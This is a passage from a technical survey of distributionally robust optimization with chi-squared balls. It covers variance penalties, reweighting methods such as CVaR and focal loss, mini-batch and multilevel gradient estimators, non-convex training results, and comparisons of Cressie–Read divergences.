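Since the bound is lower for models with less variable losses, Maurer and Pontil proposed choosing the model that minimises the mean loss plus a multiple of $\sqrt{V/N}$. In their simplest example, one model always has a loss of $1/2$, and the other has a loss of 1 with probability $1/2+\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Average-loss training picks the second, worse model whenever its average loss in the sample falls below $1/2$. The excess risk, the amount by which the chosen model's expected loss exceeds the best possible, can therefore shrink no faster than $1/\sqrt N$. With the variance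 penalty it shrinks as $1/N$. In a simulation with 500 candidate models, the penalty helped consistently, but the gain was small compared with the best model's risk of about 0.25.

The variance penalty does harm when the better models have more variable losses. This situation is familiar where minority groups are concerned, though Maurer and Pontil regard it as somewhat unnatural. The model with the lowest average loss may achieve that average by neglecting a small group, which makes its losses vary widely.

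Maurer and Pontil named computation as the most pressing open problem, because the standard deviation need not be convex in $\theta$ even if every loss is. The 2016 paper by Duchi and Namkoong illustrates this with the loss $|\theta-x|$ for $x$ uniform on $-2,-1,0,1,2$. The standard deviation is 0.748 at $\theta=0$ but 0.707 at $\theta=\pm0.25$, so it is not convex. Adding the mean does not always fix this, since the mean plus twice the standard deviation is 2.697 at 0 and 2.664 at $\pm0.25$. The robust risk at the corresponding radius, $r=4$, is the largest loss, $2+|\theta|$, which is convex and lowest at 0.

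Negative weights explain the difference. The derivative of $\bar\ell+c\,s$ with respect to one loss is $1/N$ times $1+c(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/s$, which is negative for a low enough loss if $c$ is large. For the ten losses and $c=2$, it is negative for the three examples with zero loss, so raising their losses slightly would lower the penalised objective. Weights in the chi-squared ball cannot be negative, so raising a loss never lowers the robust risk, and the robust risk stays convex.

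For small radii, the forbidden weights hardly matter. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, if the losses span a range of at most $M$, the robust risk falls short of $\bar\ell+\sqrt r\,s$ by at most $Mr$. With a radius proportional to $1/N$, the standard-deviation term is of order $1/\sqrt N$ and the shortfall is at most of order $1/N$, so the robust risk is a convex substitute for the variance penalty. Matching the standard-deviation term to the square-root term in Maurer and Pontil's bound gives $r=2\ln(2/\delta)/N$, or about 0.0007 for the 10,000 examples above.

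Other divergences lead to the same penalty as their radius shrinks. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) expands the worst case for small balls defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-ratio of two distributions. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) finds that the worst-case increase grows with the square root of the radius for smooth divergences, and *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) obtains a standard-deviation penalty for the same class. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) uses the corresponding expansion for penalised objectives, where the leading correction is the variance. With the chi-squared divergence, that correction is exact until a weight reaches 0.

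### What a shrinking radius buys

The main guarantee in the 2016 paper concerns the expected loss $R$ on new data from the original distribution. For losses between 0 and $M$ and a linear model with $d$ features, the robust solution $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$R(\hat\theta) \le \min_\theta\Big\{R(\theta)+2\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell(\theta;z))}\Big\} + \tfrac{11}{2}Mr.$$

The radius $r$ must be at least of order $d\log N/N$ for the bound to hold with high probability. If some model has both the lowest risk and almost constant losses, the square-root term nearly vanishes and the excess risk is of order $r$. At the smallest such radius, this is $1/N$ up to the factor $d\log N$, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ in standard bounds for average-loss training.

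Duchi and Namkoong construct a problem where the robust objective has this advantage. The task is to estimate the median of a quantity that is 0 with probability $1/\sqrt N$ and otherwise $-1$ or 1 with equal probability. The right answer is 0, but an imbalance in the sample sends average-loss training to $-1$ or 1. With 20 or more observations, its excess risk is at least $1/\sqrt N$ with probability at least 8.8%. The robust estimate has excess risk of at most $45\log N/N$ with probability at least $1-4/N$. Because of its large constant, this bound drops below $1/\sqrt N$ only when $N$ exceeds about 330,000.

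In both this problem and the two-model example, a few observations can move the chosen solution a long way. The advantage disappears when the solution changes smoothly with the data. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proved that in smooth problems with a fixed number of parameters, no robust or regularised method whose radius or penalty shrinks to zero can beat average-loss training in large samples. Average-loss training has no higher excess risk on average and, by Lam's measure, is no riskier. The 2016 paper had already found that the robust penalty shifts the solution away from the best parameters and usually increases the excess risk, although it does not increase it in ordinary linear regression with Gaussian noise.

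Gotoh and colleagues look for the benefit of robustness in steadier results. They penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence in a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases and evaluated it on resampled data. One setting improved the mean log-likelihood by only 1.1% but cut its variance by 33%. In a portfolio problem with 50 months of data, no amount of robustness raised the expected utility, but one setting cut the variance by 42% while lowering expected utility by 0.07%. They show that, in general, a small amount of robustness reduces the variance by almost an order of magnitude more than it changes the mean.

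### From sampling error to rare classes

The experiments in the 2016 paper went well beyond the small radii of its theory. In the first experiment on real data, a linear classifier predicted whether the HIV-1 protease, an enzyme of the virus, would cut a given protein fragment. Of the 6,590 fragments, 1,360 belonged to the rarer class that the enzyme cuts. Averages over 50 random splits, with nine tenths of the data for training, were as follows (the paper's $\rho$ of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 corresponds to $r=2\rho/N$ here):

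| Radius $r$ | Test error | Error, rare class | Error, common class | Mean logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average loss) | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% | 0.171 |
| 0.034 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% | 0.176 |
| 0.34 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% | 0.194 |
| 3.4 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% | 0.303 |

The error rate on the rare class fell by about four percentage points, and accuracy on the common class barely fell. The mean logistic loss, which the classifier was trained on, nearly doubled even though overall errors fell, and Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain this.

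In a second experiment, a classifier sorted Reuters news articles into four topics after training on about 80,000 articles in each run. At $r\approx2.5$ it found 76.8% of the articles on economics, the rarest topic, compared with 67.6% for average-loss training. Its precision on that topic, the share of articles it labelled as economics that were on economics, fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. At $r\approx25$ it found 79.7%, but precision fell to 74.8%.

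The guarantee does not explain these gains. The HIV data have 50,960 features and only 5,931 training examples per split, so a radius of order $d\log N/N$ would exceed the range in which the bound applies. The best result also came at $r=3.4$, whereas the rule $r=2\ln(2/\delta)/N$ gives about 0.001 at 95% confidence. A radius of 3.4 allows the mix of examples to change far more than sampling error would change it. Duchi and Namkoong studied this setting in their later work on distribution shift, where the radius stays fixed as data accumulate.

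### Other ways to favour hard examples

*Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) describes robust optimisation as one of several reweighting techniques that improve on average-loss training by giving hard examples more weight. Three others are in common use:

- Hard-example mining trains on the examples with the highest losses, all weighted equally, and ignores the rest. If it keeps a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the data, it minimises CVaR at level $\alpha$.
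- Exponentially tilted loss replaces the mean by $\frac1t\log E_P[e^{t\ell}]$, which makes the weights proportional to $e^{t\ell}$. It equals the penalised robust risk for the Kullback–Leibler divergence at price $1/t$.
- Focal loss multiplies the usual classification loss, $-\log p$, by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

The next table applies them to the ten losses, with the weights scaled to average 1. For focal loss, the weight is the factor by which the method multiplies the gradient of the original loss. The tilt is set so that its weights have a chi-squared divergence of about 4, like those in the first two rows.

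| Loss | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared ball, $r=4$ | 6.22 | 3.33 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The two hardest examples | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential tilt, $t=1.15$ | 6.72 | 2.13 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma=2$ | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.21 | 0 |

Mining drops examples below a cutoff and weights the rest equally. The tilt never drops an example entirely, but its weights grow exponentially with the loss rather than linearly, so a single extreme loss can dominate. Focal loss reduces the influence of easy examples but does not favour the hardest, and it gives a loss of 2 more weight than a loss of 5. Its factor also depends only on the example's own loss, whereas the weights in the other three methods depend on the rest of the data too. Focal loss therefore does not correspond to a fixed ball of distributions and gives no bound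 on the worst case over one.

### One fixed reweighting gives the same model

If the losses are convex, the final model could also have been found by minimizing an average loss with fixed weights, even though the weights change during training. When the robust risk is differentiable at its minimum, the weighted sum of the gradients is zero there, so the model also minimizes the average loss under those weights. When the worst case is not unique, the minimax theorem still guarantees that a suitable set of weights exists.

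Suppose a model predicts a single number $\theta$ for everyone, with squared loss, and the true value is 0 for 80% of people and 1 for the other 20%. Average-loss training predicts 0.2, which gives risks of 0.04 for the majority and 0.64 for the minority. At $r=0.25$, the worst case raises the minority's share to 40% and the robust prediction is 0.4, with risks of 0.16 and 0.36. Average-loss training would give the same prediction if each minority example counted $2\tfrac23$ times as much as a majority one. For $r \ge 0.5625$, the robust prediction is 0.5 and both risks are 0.25. Every distribution in the ball then gives the same average loss, and average-loss training would reproduce the robust prediction if each group had half the total weight.

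Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, examine how much of this equivalence holds for neural networks. They show that a local minimum of the worst-case loss over a finite set of distributions is still a stationary point of the average loss on some fixed mixture of them, and that the same is true of infinite sets under further conditions. But a stationary point need not be a minimum. In their counterexample, two mirror-image S-shaped loss curves cross at a point where both are concave. The larger of the two losses is lowest there, but their average has a local maximum.

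Słowik and Bottou consider such cases unlikely in large networks, where training typically meets only very weak downward curvature. The usual algorithms, which alternate between updating the weights and the model, would miss such a solution anyway. They conclude that, in practice, running one of these algorithms is not substantially different from average-loss training on well-chosen weights. Nobody knows those weights beforehand, and the robust objective is a way of finding them. It cannot do more for a group than weighting can, and no choice of weights brings a group's risk below the lowest that the same type of model could reach if optimized for that group alone.

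## Can the objective be trained on large datasets and neural networks?

Average-loss training scales to large datasets because each step needs only a small random batch. The mean gradient over the batch is an unbiased estimate of the mean gradient over all the data, meaning that it is right on average, and computing it takes the same amount of work regardless of the dataset's size. A small batch doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the robust gradient, because an example's weight depends on how its loss compares with the losses of all the other examples, and the batch contains only a few of them.

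### Small batches underestimate the robust risk

The obvious thing to try is to treat each batch as a small dataset with its own chi-squared ball of radius $r$. Let $\bar R_n(\theta)$ be the average robust risk of a random batch of $n$ examples. The dual form shows how it compares with the robust risk of the whole dataset. If we keep the multiplier $\lambda$ in the dual, each example $z$ contributes

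$$h(\eta,\lambda;z)=\frac{(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta)_+^2}{4\lambda}+(1+r)\lambda+\eta,$$

and therefore

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta;r)=\inf_{\eta,\lambda}E\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(\eta,\lambda;z_i)\Big]\;\ge\;E\Big[\inf_{\eta,\lambda}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(\eta,\lambda;z_i)\Big]=\bar R_n(\theta).$$

The left side uses one pair $(\eta,\lambda)$ for all batches, while the right side minimizes over the pair separately for each batch, which can only lower the value. Levy and colleagues attribute the bias to this exchange of infimum and expectation. The batch gradients are biased too, so training with them moves towards the minimum of $\bar R_n$ instead of the minimum of the robust risk.

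The ten losses from the earlier example have a robust risk of 4.58 at $r=4$. In a batch of five or fewer, a ball of that radius is large enough to put all the weight on the highest loss, so the average batch risk is just the expected maximum:

| Batch size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average robust risk | 1.70 | 2.61 | 3.17 | 3.56 | 3.83 | 4.58 |

If each batch contains only one example, that example must have weight 1, so robust training is the same as average-loss training, whatever the radius.

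### Methods that keep track of every example

We can remove the bias by using all the data at every step. Theoretical comparisons usually count the single-example gradients needed to bring the robust risk within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, for convex losses with bounded gradients. These counts omit constants and logarithmic factors. Average-loss training needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradients. The full-batch subgradient method, a version of gradient descent that also works for functions with kinks, needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps on the robust risk, and each step uses $N$ gradients, for a total of $N/\varepsilon^2$.

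*Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* proposes starting with small batches and enlarging them to the full dataset as training goes on, but it does not bound the rate of convergence.

In 2016 Namkoong and Duchi proposed a stochastic primal-dual method, in a different paper from their one on variance. It stores a probability for each of the $N$ examples as a running estimate of the worst case. Each step has three parts:

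1. Draw a batch according to the stored probabilities and take an ordinary gradient step on its mean loss.
2. Raise the probabilities of the examples in the batch, by more if their losses are higher.
3. Project the probabilities back onto the chi-squared ball.

The gradient in the first part is unbiased for the stored probabilities because the batch is sampled from them. Levy and colleagues give the method's total as $(1+rN)/\varepsilon^2$ gradients, where $r$ is the radius. This is the best possible when $r$ is around $1/N$, the range that suits sampling error. For a fixed radius, the bound grows in proportion to $N$, and at radii of about 1 or more it is no better than the full-batch bound.

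The method can do better in practice than its bound suggests. On 60,600 images of digits, it beat the mini-batch method that Levy and colleagues had developed. They explain that the factor $N$ stands in for the sum of the squared losses, which is much smaller once the model classifies most images correctly and confidently. But the step size for the probabilities is hard to choose. The best value for the chi-squared ball was $3\times10^{-7}$ on the digits and $3\times10^{-11}$ on ImageNet, which has about twenty times as many images.

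### Stochastic gradients on the dual form

The dual form seems easier to optimise. It is an average of $h$ over the examples, so a single random example gives unbiased gradients with respect to $\theta$, $\eta$ and $\lambda$. This method works for the penalised form, where $\lambda$ is fixed and only $\theta$ and $\eta$ need updating. It takes about $1/(\lambda^2\varepsilon^2)$ gradients, regardless of $N$.

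In the constrained form $\lambda$ is one of the unknowns, and it appears in a denominator. The derivative that drives its updates is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial\lambda}=1+r-\frac{(\ell-\eta)_+^2}{4\lambda^2}.$$

For the ten losses at $r=4$, with $\eta$ and $\lambda$ at their best values of 2.845 and 0.173, this derivative is 5 for each of the seven lowest losses and about $-33.7$ for the highest. The average over all ten is zero, as it should be at a minimum, but no single example's derivative is close to zero. If $\lambda$ were half as large, the derivative for the highest loss would be about $-150$. Namkoong and Duchi reported that stochastic gradients on this dual failed to converge in practice, so they turned to the primal-dual method.

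Hashimoto and colleagues avoid the difficulty by fixing $\eta$, so that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can be used without bias. However, the radius is then no longer fixed. The threshold of 2.845 corresponds to $r=4$ for the ten losses, but if training lowered every positive loss by 1, the same threshold would correspond to $r\approx6.9$. If all the losses fell below the threshold, the gradient would be zero and training would stop. A search over $\eta$ can recover the intended radius, but each value tried needs a separate training run.

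### Robust gradients from mini-batches

Levy and colleagues went back to the biased batch gradient and asked how large a batch has to be before the bias stops mattering. One training step for the constrained form looks like this:

```
draw n random examples and compute their losses l[1..n]
find the threshold eta at which
    mean((l - eta)+^2) = (1 + r) * mean((l - eta)+)^2
for each i:
    q[i] = (l[i] - eta)+ / sum over j of (l[j] - eta)+
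theta = theta - step_size * sum over i of q[i] * gradient(l[i])
```

The last line treats the probabilities $q$ as constants, as Danskin's theorem allows. If no threshold meets the condition, all the probability goes to the examples with the highest loss. For the penalised form, the condition on the threshold becomes `mean((l - eta)+) = 2 * lambda`.

The bounds in the next table are for losses between 0 and $B$ and gradients no longer than $G$:

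| Objective | Bias of the batch risk, at most of order | Variance of the batch gradient, at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | $B\sqrt{(1+r)\log n/n}$ | no general bound that shrinks with $n$ |
| Penalised | $B^2/(\lambda n)$ | $G^2(1+B/\lambda)/n$ |
| CVaR | $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ | $G^2/(\alpha n)$ |

The square root in the first row comes from cases like one where the loss is $B$ with probability $1/(1+r)$ and 0 otherwise. The ball is then just large enough to put all the weight on the high losses, so the robust risk is $B$. A batch with too few high losses has a lower robust risk, but a batch with too many still has a robust risk of $B$, so the sampling errors do not cancel. At $r=4$, the batch risk falls short of $B$ by about 19% on average with 10 examples and by about 4% with 100.

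The penalised form has a smaller bias because its dual is smooth and convex in the threshold. Let $f_n(\eta)$ be the dual for one batch, with its minimum at $\eta_n$, and let $\eta^*$ be the best threshold for the whole dataset. Convexity gives

$$f_n(\eta_n)\ge f_n(\eta^*)+f_n'(\eta^*)(\eta_n-\eta^*).$$

Averaged over batches, the left-hand side is the batch version of the objective and $f_n(\eta^*)$ is the true objective. The slope $f_n'(\eta^*)$ averages zero, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the bias is at most the standard deviation of the slope times that of $\eta_n$. Both are of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the bias is at most of order $1/n$. The other objectives also have a bias of order $1/n$ if the losses are spread out without large gaps.

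To get within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the constrained form needs batches of about $(1+r)/\varepsilon^2$ examples and $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, or $(1+r)/\varepsilon^4$ gradients in total. The penalised form needs batches of only $1/(\lambda\varepsilon)$ examples over the same number of steps, for a total of $1/(\lambda\varepsilon^3)$. If the loss is smooth and $\lambda$ is not too small, Nesterov's accelerated gradient method can use the low variance of large batches to finish in about $1/\varepsilon$ steps, which reduces the total to $1/(\lambda\varepsilon^2)$.

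### Why a cap is harder than a price

The variance bound for the penalised form follows from how the weights respond when one loss in the batch changes. If that loss rises, its own weight and the threshold both rise, so none of the other weights can rise. The other weights fall by a total equal to the changed example's gain. One example can therefore change the gradient only in proportion to its own weight, which is small on average in a large batch.

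In the constrained form a change in one loss also changes $\lambda$, so some of the other weights may rise while others fall. Levy and colleagues show how badly this can turn out. For each batch size $n$ they construct a dataset with three kinds of example:

- a rare kind with a loss of 1, which is absent from about half of all batches
- a common kind with a tiny loss of $1/(30n)$, which makes up a share $1/(1+r)$ of the data
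- a remainder with a loss of 0.

Examples of the common kind have gradients pointing one way, and all the others have gradients pointing the opposite way. When a batch has no rare example and enough common ones, the common ones get all the weight, even though their losses are barely above zero, because the constrained form depends only on relative differences between losses. When the batch includes a rare example, much of the weight moves to examples with the opposite gradient. The batch gradient therefore has a variance of at least order $G^2r^2/(2+r)^2$, however large $n$ is. The penalised form would avoid this, because a loss difference far smaller than $\lambda$ hardly changes the weights.

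### Large batches at the price of small ones

Multilevel Monte Carlo is a general technique for estimating a quantity that requires a large sample while usually drawing a small one. Levy and colleagues adapted a version by Blanchet and Glynn. For each step they draw a random level $J$, which equals $j$ with probability $p_j=2^{-j}$ up to a maximum level that takes the remaining probability. They then sample $2^Jn_0$ examples and compute

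$$\hat g = g(\text{first } n_0)+\frac{1}{p_J}\Big[g(\text{all})-\tfrac12 g(\text{first half})-\tfrac12 g(\text{second half})\Big],$$

where $g$ is the robust gradient of the examples in brackets. The average of the square bracket at level $j$ is the expected gradient for a batch of $2^jn_0$ minus the expected gradient for a batch half that size. Dividing by $p_J$ makes up for how seldom a level comes up, so the differences add up to the expected gradient for the largest batch. With $n_0=10$ and a maximum level of 10, the estimator has the same small bias as a batch of 10,240 but uses 110 examples on average.

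The occasional large corrections add variance. In the penalised form, this variance grows only logarithmically with the largest batch size, and the method needs about $1/(\lambda\varepsilon^2)$ gradients without any smoothness assumption. In the constrained form, the variance can grow in proportion to that size, which cancels the saving in gradient computations.

For the constrained form, Levy and colleagues minimise the penalised risk plus $\lambda r$ over $\theta$ and $\lambda$ together. They show that only values of $\lambda$ between about $\varepsilon/(2r)$ and $B/r$ matter. A single run over this range would need about $1/\varepsilon^5$ gradients, more than simple mini-batches need, because the variance is worst when $\lambda$ is small and the steps are largest when $\lambda$ is large. So they split the range into intervals whose upper end is twice the lower end, run the method separately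 on each, and keep the solution with the lowest estimated objective. This reduces the total to $r/\varepsilon^3$ gradients. For $\varepsilon=B/100$, it takes about eight runs.

### How many gradients are unavoidable?

The table collects the counts for convex losses:

| Method | Constrained form | Penalised form |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch | $N/\varepsilon^2$ | $N/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Primal-dual | $(1+rN)/\varepsilon^2$ | |
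| Stochastic gradients on the dual | no guarantee | $1/(\lambda^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Mini-batches | $(1+r)/\varepsilon^4$ | $1/(\lambda\varepsilon^3)$, or $1/(\lambda\varepsilon^2)$ for smooth losses |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | $r/\varepsilon^3$ with the doubling scheme | $1/(\lambda\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Lower bound for any sampling method | $r/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/(\lambda\varepsilon^2)$ |

The number of gradient evaluations that the mini-batch and multilevel methods need does not depend on the number of examples. It also does not depend on the number of parameters, for a given bound on the gradients and the range of $\theta$. Levy and colleagues were the first to prove this for chi-squared balls. Ignoring constants, the multilevel method needs fewer gradient evaluations than the full-batch method once $N$ exceeds $r/\varepsilon$, which is 200 examples for $r=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

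The lower bounds apply to any method that learns about the data by drawing random examples and computing their losses and gradients. For the penalised form, the proof uses a problem in which only a fraction of the examples, proportional to $\lambda$, are informative. A method needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ informative examples, so it must draw about $1/(\lambda\varepsilon^2)$ examples in total. The multilevel method matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, so it is nearly optimal for the penalised form.

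In 2020, the constrained form still had a gap between the doubling scheme's rate of $r/\varepsilon^3$ and Duchi and Namkoong's lower bound of $r/\varepsilon^2$. A cutting-plane method, which repeatedly discards parts of the parameter space that cannot contain the minimum, needs only about $r^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ gradients, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$ can therefore be unavoidable only when $d$ is large. *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (2022) reaches nearly optimal complexity for balls defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a constraint need not rule out a good rate. That result does not cover the chi-squared ball, and it is unclear whether the gap there has closed.

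### Digits and ImageNet

Levy and colleagues tested the methods on two image classification tasks. One mixed 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones. The other was ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. In both they trained only a linear classifier on features from a fixed neural network, which keeps the problem convex. The table shows how many epochs, or passes' worth of gradients, each batch size needed to get within 2% of the best training objective (their $\rho=1$ is $r=2$ here, and their penalties of 0.05 and 0.4 are $\lambda=0.025$ and 0.2):

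| Task and objective | Batch of 50 | Batch of 500 | Batch of 5,000 | Full batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, constrained | not reached | 74 | 60 | 570 |
| Digits, penalised | 107 | 104 | 131 | 1,680 |
| ImageNet, constrained | 5 | 5 | 5 | 160 |
| ImageNet, penalised | 5 | 5 | 5 | 180 |

Across the objectives, including CVaR, the best mini-batch method needed between 9 and 36 times fewer gradients than the full-batch method. Training time also depends on how efficiently the hardware processes a batch. On ImageNet with four processors, training with the penalised form took 16.5 minutes with batches of 5,000, more than six hours with the full batch and about 14 hours with batches of 10.

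The paper describes the bias as negligible even at a batch size of 10. The ImageNet results fit this claim, since batches of that size got within 2% of the optimum in 6 or 7 epochs. The digits results fit it less well, because the penalised form never got within 2% with batches of 10, and the constrained form never did with batches of 50. The 300-epoch budget should have been enough, since larger batches needed at most 131 epochs.

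Batches of 10 work, which is surprising given how loose the bounds are at that size. Levy and colleagues measured the bias at the end of training to check whether it was smaller than the theory predicts. It was large for small batches, and in most cases it shrank as $1/n$. They tentatively suggest that the bias hardly changes from one set of parameters to another, so it lowers the objective by nearly the same amount everywhere without moving the minimum much.

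The multilevel method, which has the best guarantees, did worst. Starting from 10 examples, it never got within 2% on either task for the penalised form, because its gradients were too noisy. Stochastic gradients on the dual did about as well as mini-batches on the digits when $\lambda$ was 0.025, but fell further behind as $\lambda$ was lowered to 0.00025, as their $1/\lambda^2$ bound suggests. The simple mini-batch step is the natural choice for a developer, with batches of a few hundred examples or more. It also lowered the log loss of the worst digit subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with average-loss training.

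### Neural networks

The bias and variance bounds do not require convex losses, so the same mini-batch step can be used for neural networks. Training may not reach the global minimum, so researchers look for an approximate stationary point, where the gradient of the objective has norm at most $\varepsilon$. Because $\varepsilon$ now bounds the gradient, the rates for reaching such a point are not comparable with the rates above.

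Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved the first such rate for general smooth losses and a broad class of divergences, using the dual of the penalised form. The standard theory does not apply, because the dual squares the excess losses. If a loss grows like $x^2$, the objective grows like $x^4$, so its curvature has no upper limit. The noise in the gradients has none either. Jin and colleagues found that both can be large only where the gradient itself is large. Their remedy is to take steps of a fixed length:

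$$m\leftarrow\beta m+(1-\beta)\,g,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\gamma\,\frac{m}{\|m\|},$$

where $w$ contains the parameters and a rescaled threshold, $g$ is the batch gradient of the dual, and $m$ is a running average of past gradients. Large gradients then cannot throw the parameters far off course. The method reaches a stationary point after about $1/\varepsilon^4$ gradients, which is the best possible order even for ordinary smooth non-convex training. The bound depends heavily on the price of divergence, however. For small $\lambda$ it grows as $1/\lambda^3$.

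They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, with $\lambda=0.1$. (Their paper defines the chi-squared divergence with a factor of 1/2 but lists the conjugate for the version without it. If their code uses that conjugate, their $\lambda$ is the same as the one here.) The first task was to predict people's ages from more than 160,000 photographs of faces. Plain stochastic gradient descent had not converged after 100 epochs, whereas the normalised method converged in 25. The second task used a version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset with between 1,425 and 4,985 training images per class. Normalised steps gave higher test accuracy than ordinary momentum on the same robust objective in all ten classes, and raised accuracy in the worst class from 44.8% to 49.8%. Some of the robust objective's apparent weakness may therefore come from failing to minimise it.

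Two later papers extend the non-convex theory. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) treats the constrained form for a family of divergences that includes the chi-squared. Its method keeps both $\lambda$ and $\eta$ as variables in the dual, and the computation per step does not depend on the size of the dataset. *Differentially Private Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the model. Robust training makes this harder because it gives some examples far more weight than others.

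Existing software covers most of these uses. The code from Levy and colleagues works with PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, and adds three lines to an ordinary training loop. Liu, Wang and colleagues present a Python library in *DRO* with 14 robust formulations and nine types of model, which combine into 79 methods. The library solves the chi-squared problem exactly for linear and kernel models and approximately for tree ensembles and neural networks. They report speed-ups of 10 to more than 1,000 times over baseline implementations, but the detailed timings are for formulations other than the chi-squared ball.

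## Why use the chi-squared divergence rather than another distance?

At the small radii used to guard against sampling error, the choice of divergence hardly matters, because all the smooth ones lead to the same standard-deviation penalty. At the fixed radii used for minority groups, the choice affects which shifts the worst case can include, how hard the worst case is to compute and how much data is needed to estimate it. Many of the alternatives belong to a single family, which makes them easy to compare.

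### The Cressie–Read family

Duchi and Namkoong work with the Cressie–Read divergences, which have one parameter, the order $k$. The ball of order $k$ contains the distributions with $E_P[f_k(L)]\le\rho$, where

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}.$$

Order 2 is the chi-squared divergence with the half, so $r=2\rho$ there. The limit as $k$ approaches 1 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For $k>1$, capping the divergence is the same as capping the $k$-th moment of the weights, as *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) notes:

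$$E_P[L^k]\le 1+k(k-1)\rho.$$

The earlier proof of the dual form needs only one change. Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz to other powers, turns the squared excess loss into a power $k_*=k/(k-1)$:

$$R_k(\theta)=\min_\eta\Big\{c_k\,\big(E_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]\big)^{1/k_*}+\eta\Big\},\qquad c_k=\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}.$$

The worst-case weights are proportional to $(\ell-\eta)_+^{1/(k-1)}$, so they grow with the square of the excess loss $\ell-\eta$ at $k=1.5$, linearly at $k=2$ and with its cube root at $k=4$. If $k$ goes to infinity while $c_k$ stays at $1/\alpha$, the weights approach a step function of the loss and the formula becomes the dual of CVaR at level $\alpha$. In the KL limit, the weights grow exponentially with the loss.

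Every member of the family requires finding one threshold and gives a convex problem whenever the loss is convex. The chi-squared ball is easier to compute with than most other orders because its threshold comes from a quadratic equation and linear models can be fitted with a second-order cone programme. For general $k$, Duchi and Namkoong had to add a more specialised type of cone to an open-source package. CVaR is simpler still, because for linear models it needs only a linear programme.

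### Which shifts does each ball admit?

A fair comparison needs balls of comparable size. Suppose we choose each radius so that the ball just contains the distribution of a group with share $\alpha$. This distribution has weight $1/\alpha$ on the group and 0 elsewhere, so the cap on the $k$-th moment has to be $\alpha^{1-k}$. Since $E_P[L^k]=E_Q[L^{k-1}]$, the condition for a distribution $Q$ to be in the ball is

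$$\big(E_Q[L^{k-1}]\big)^{1/(k-1)}\le\frac1\alpha.$$

The left side is a power mean of the weights, computed under $Q$. It is the largest weight for CVaR, the arithmetic mean for the chi-squared ball and the geometric mean for the KL ball. A power mean never decreases as its order increases, so the CVaR set lies inside the chi-squared ball of radius $r=1/\alpha-1$, which lies inside the KL ball of radius $\log(1/\alpha)$.

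The next table gives the worst-case weights for the ten losses from the earlier example, with $\alpha=0.2$:

| Set | Order $k$ | Loss 5 | Loss 4 | Loss 3 | Loss 2 or less | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | $\infty$ | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Cressie–Read | 4 | 5.47 | 4.34 | 0.19 | 0 | 4.53 |
| Chi-squared | 2 | 6.22 | 3.33 | 0.45 | 0 | 4.58 |
| Cressie–Read | 1.5 | 6.72 | 2.75 | 0.53 | 0 | 4.62 |
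| KL | 1 | 7.81 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.08 or less | 4.71 |

The differences are modest here because no loss exceeds 5, but they can be infinite when losses are unbounded. The robust risk of order $k$ is finite if the loss has a finite moment of order $k_*$, which for the chi-squared ball means a finite variance. For the KL ball, as Duchi and Namkoong point out, it is finite only if the exponential moment $E_P[e^{t\ell}]$ is finite for some positive $t$. For example, if the loss is the squared error of a regression whose errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, the KL robust risk is infinite at every positive radius, whereas the chi-squared robust risk is finite at every radius. The KL robust risk computed on a finite training set is always finite, but in this example it grows without limit as data accumulate.

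Total variation, which is outside this family, is more extreme. It measures the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Kuhn and colleagues report that its worst case, when only reweightings are allowed, combines CVaR with the largest possible loss. In the ten-loss example, the worst case in the smallest total variation ball that contains the minority's distribution puts 90% of the probability on the single example with a loss of 5, so the robust risk is 4.9.

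### How much data does the estimate need?

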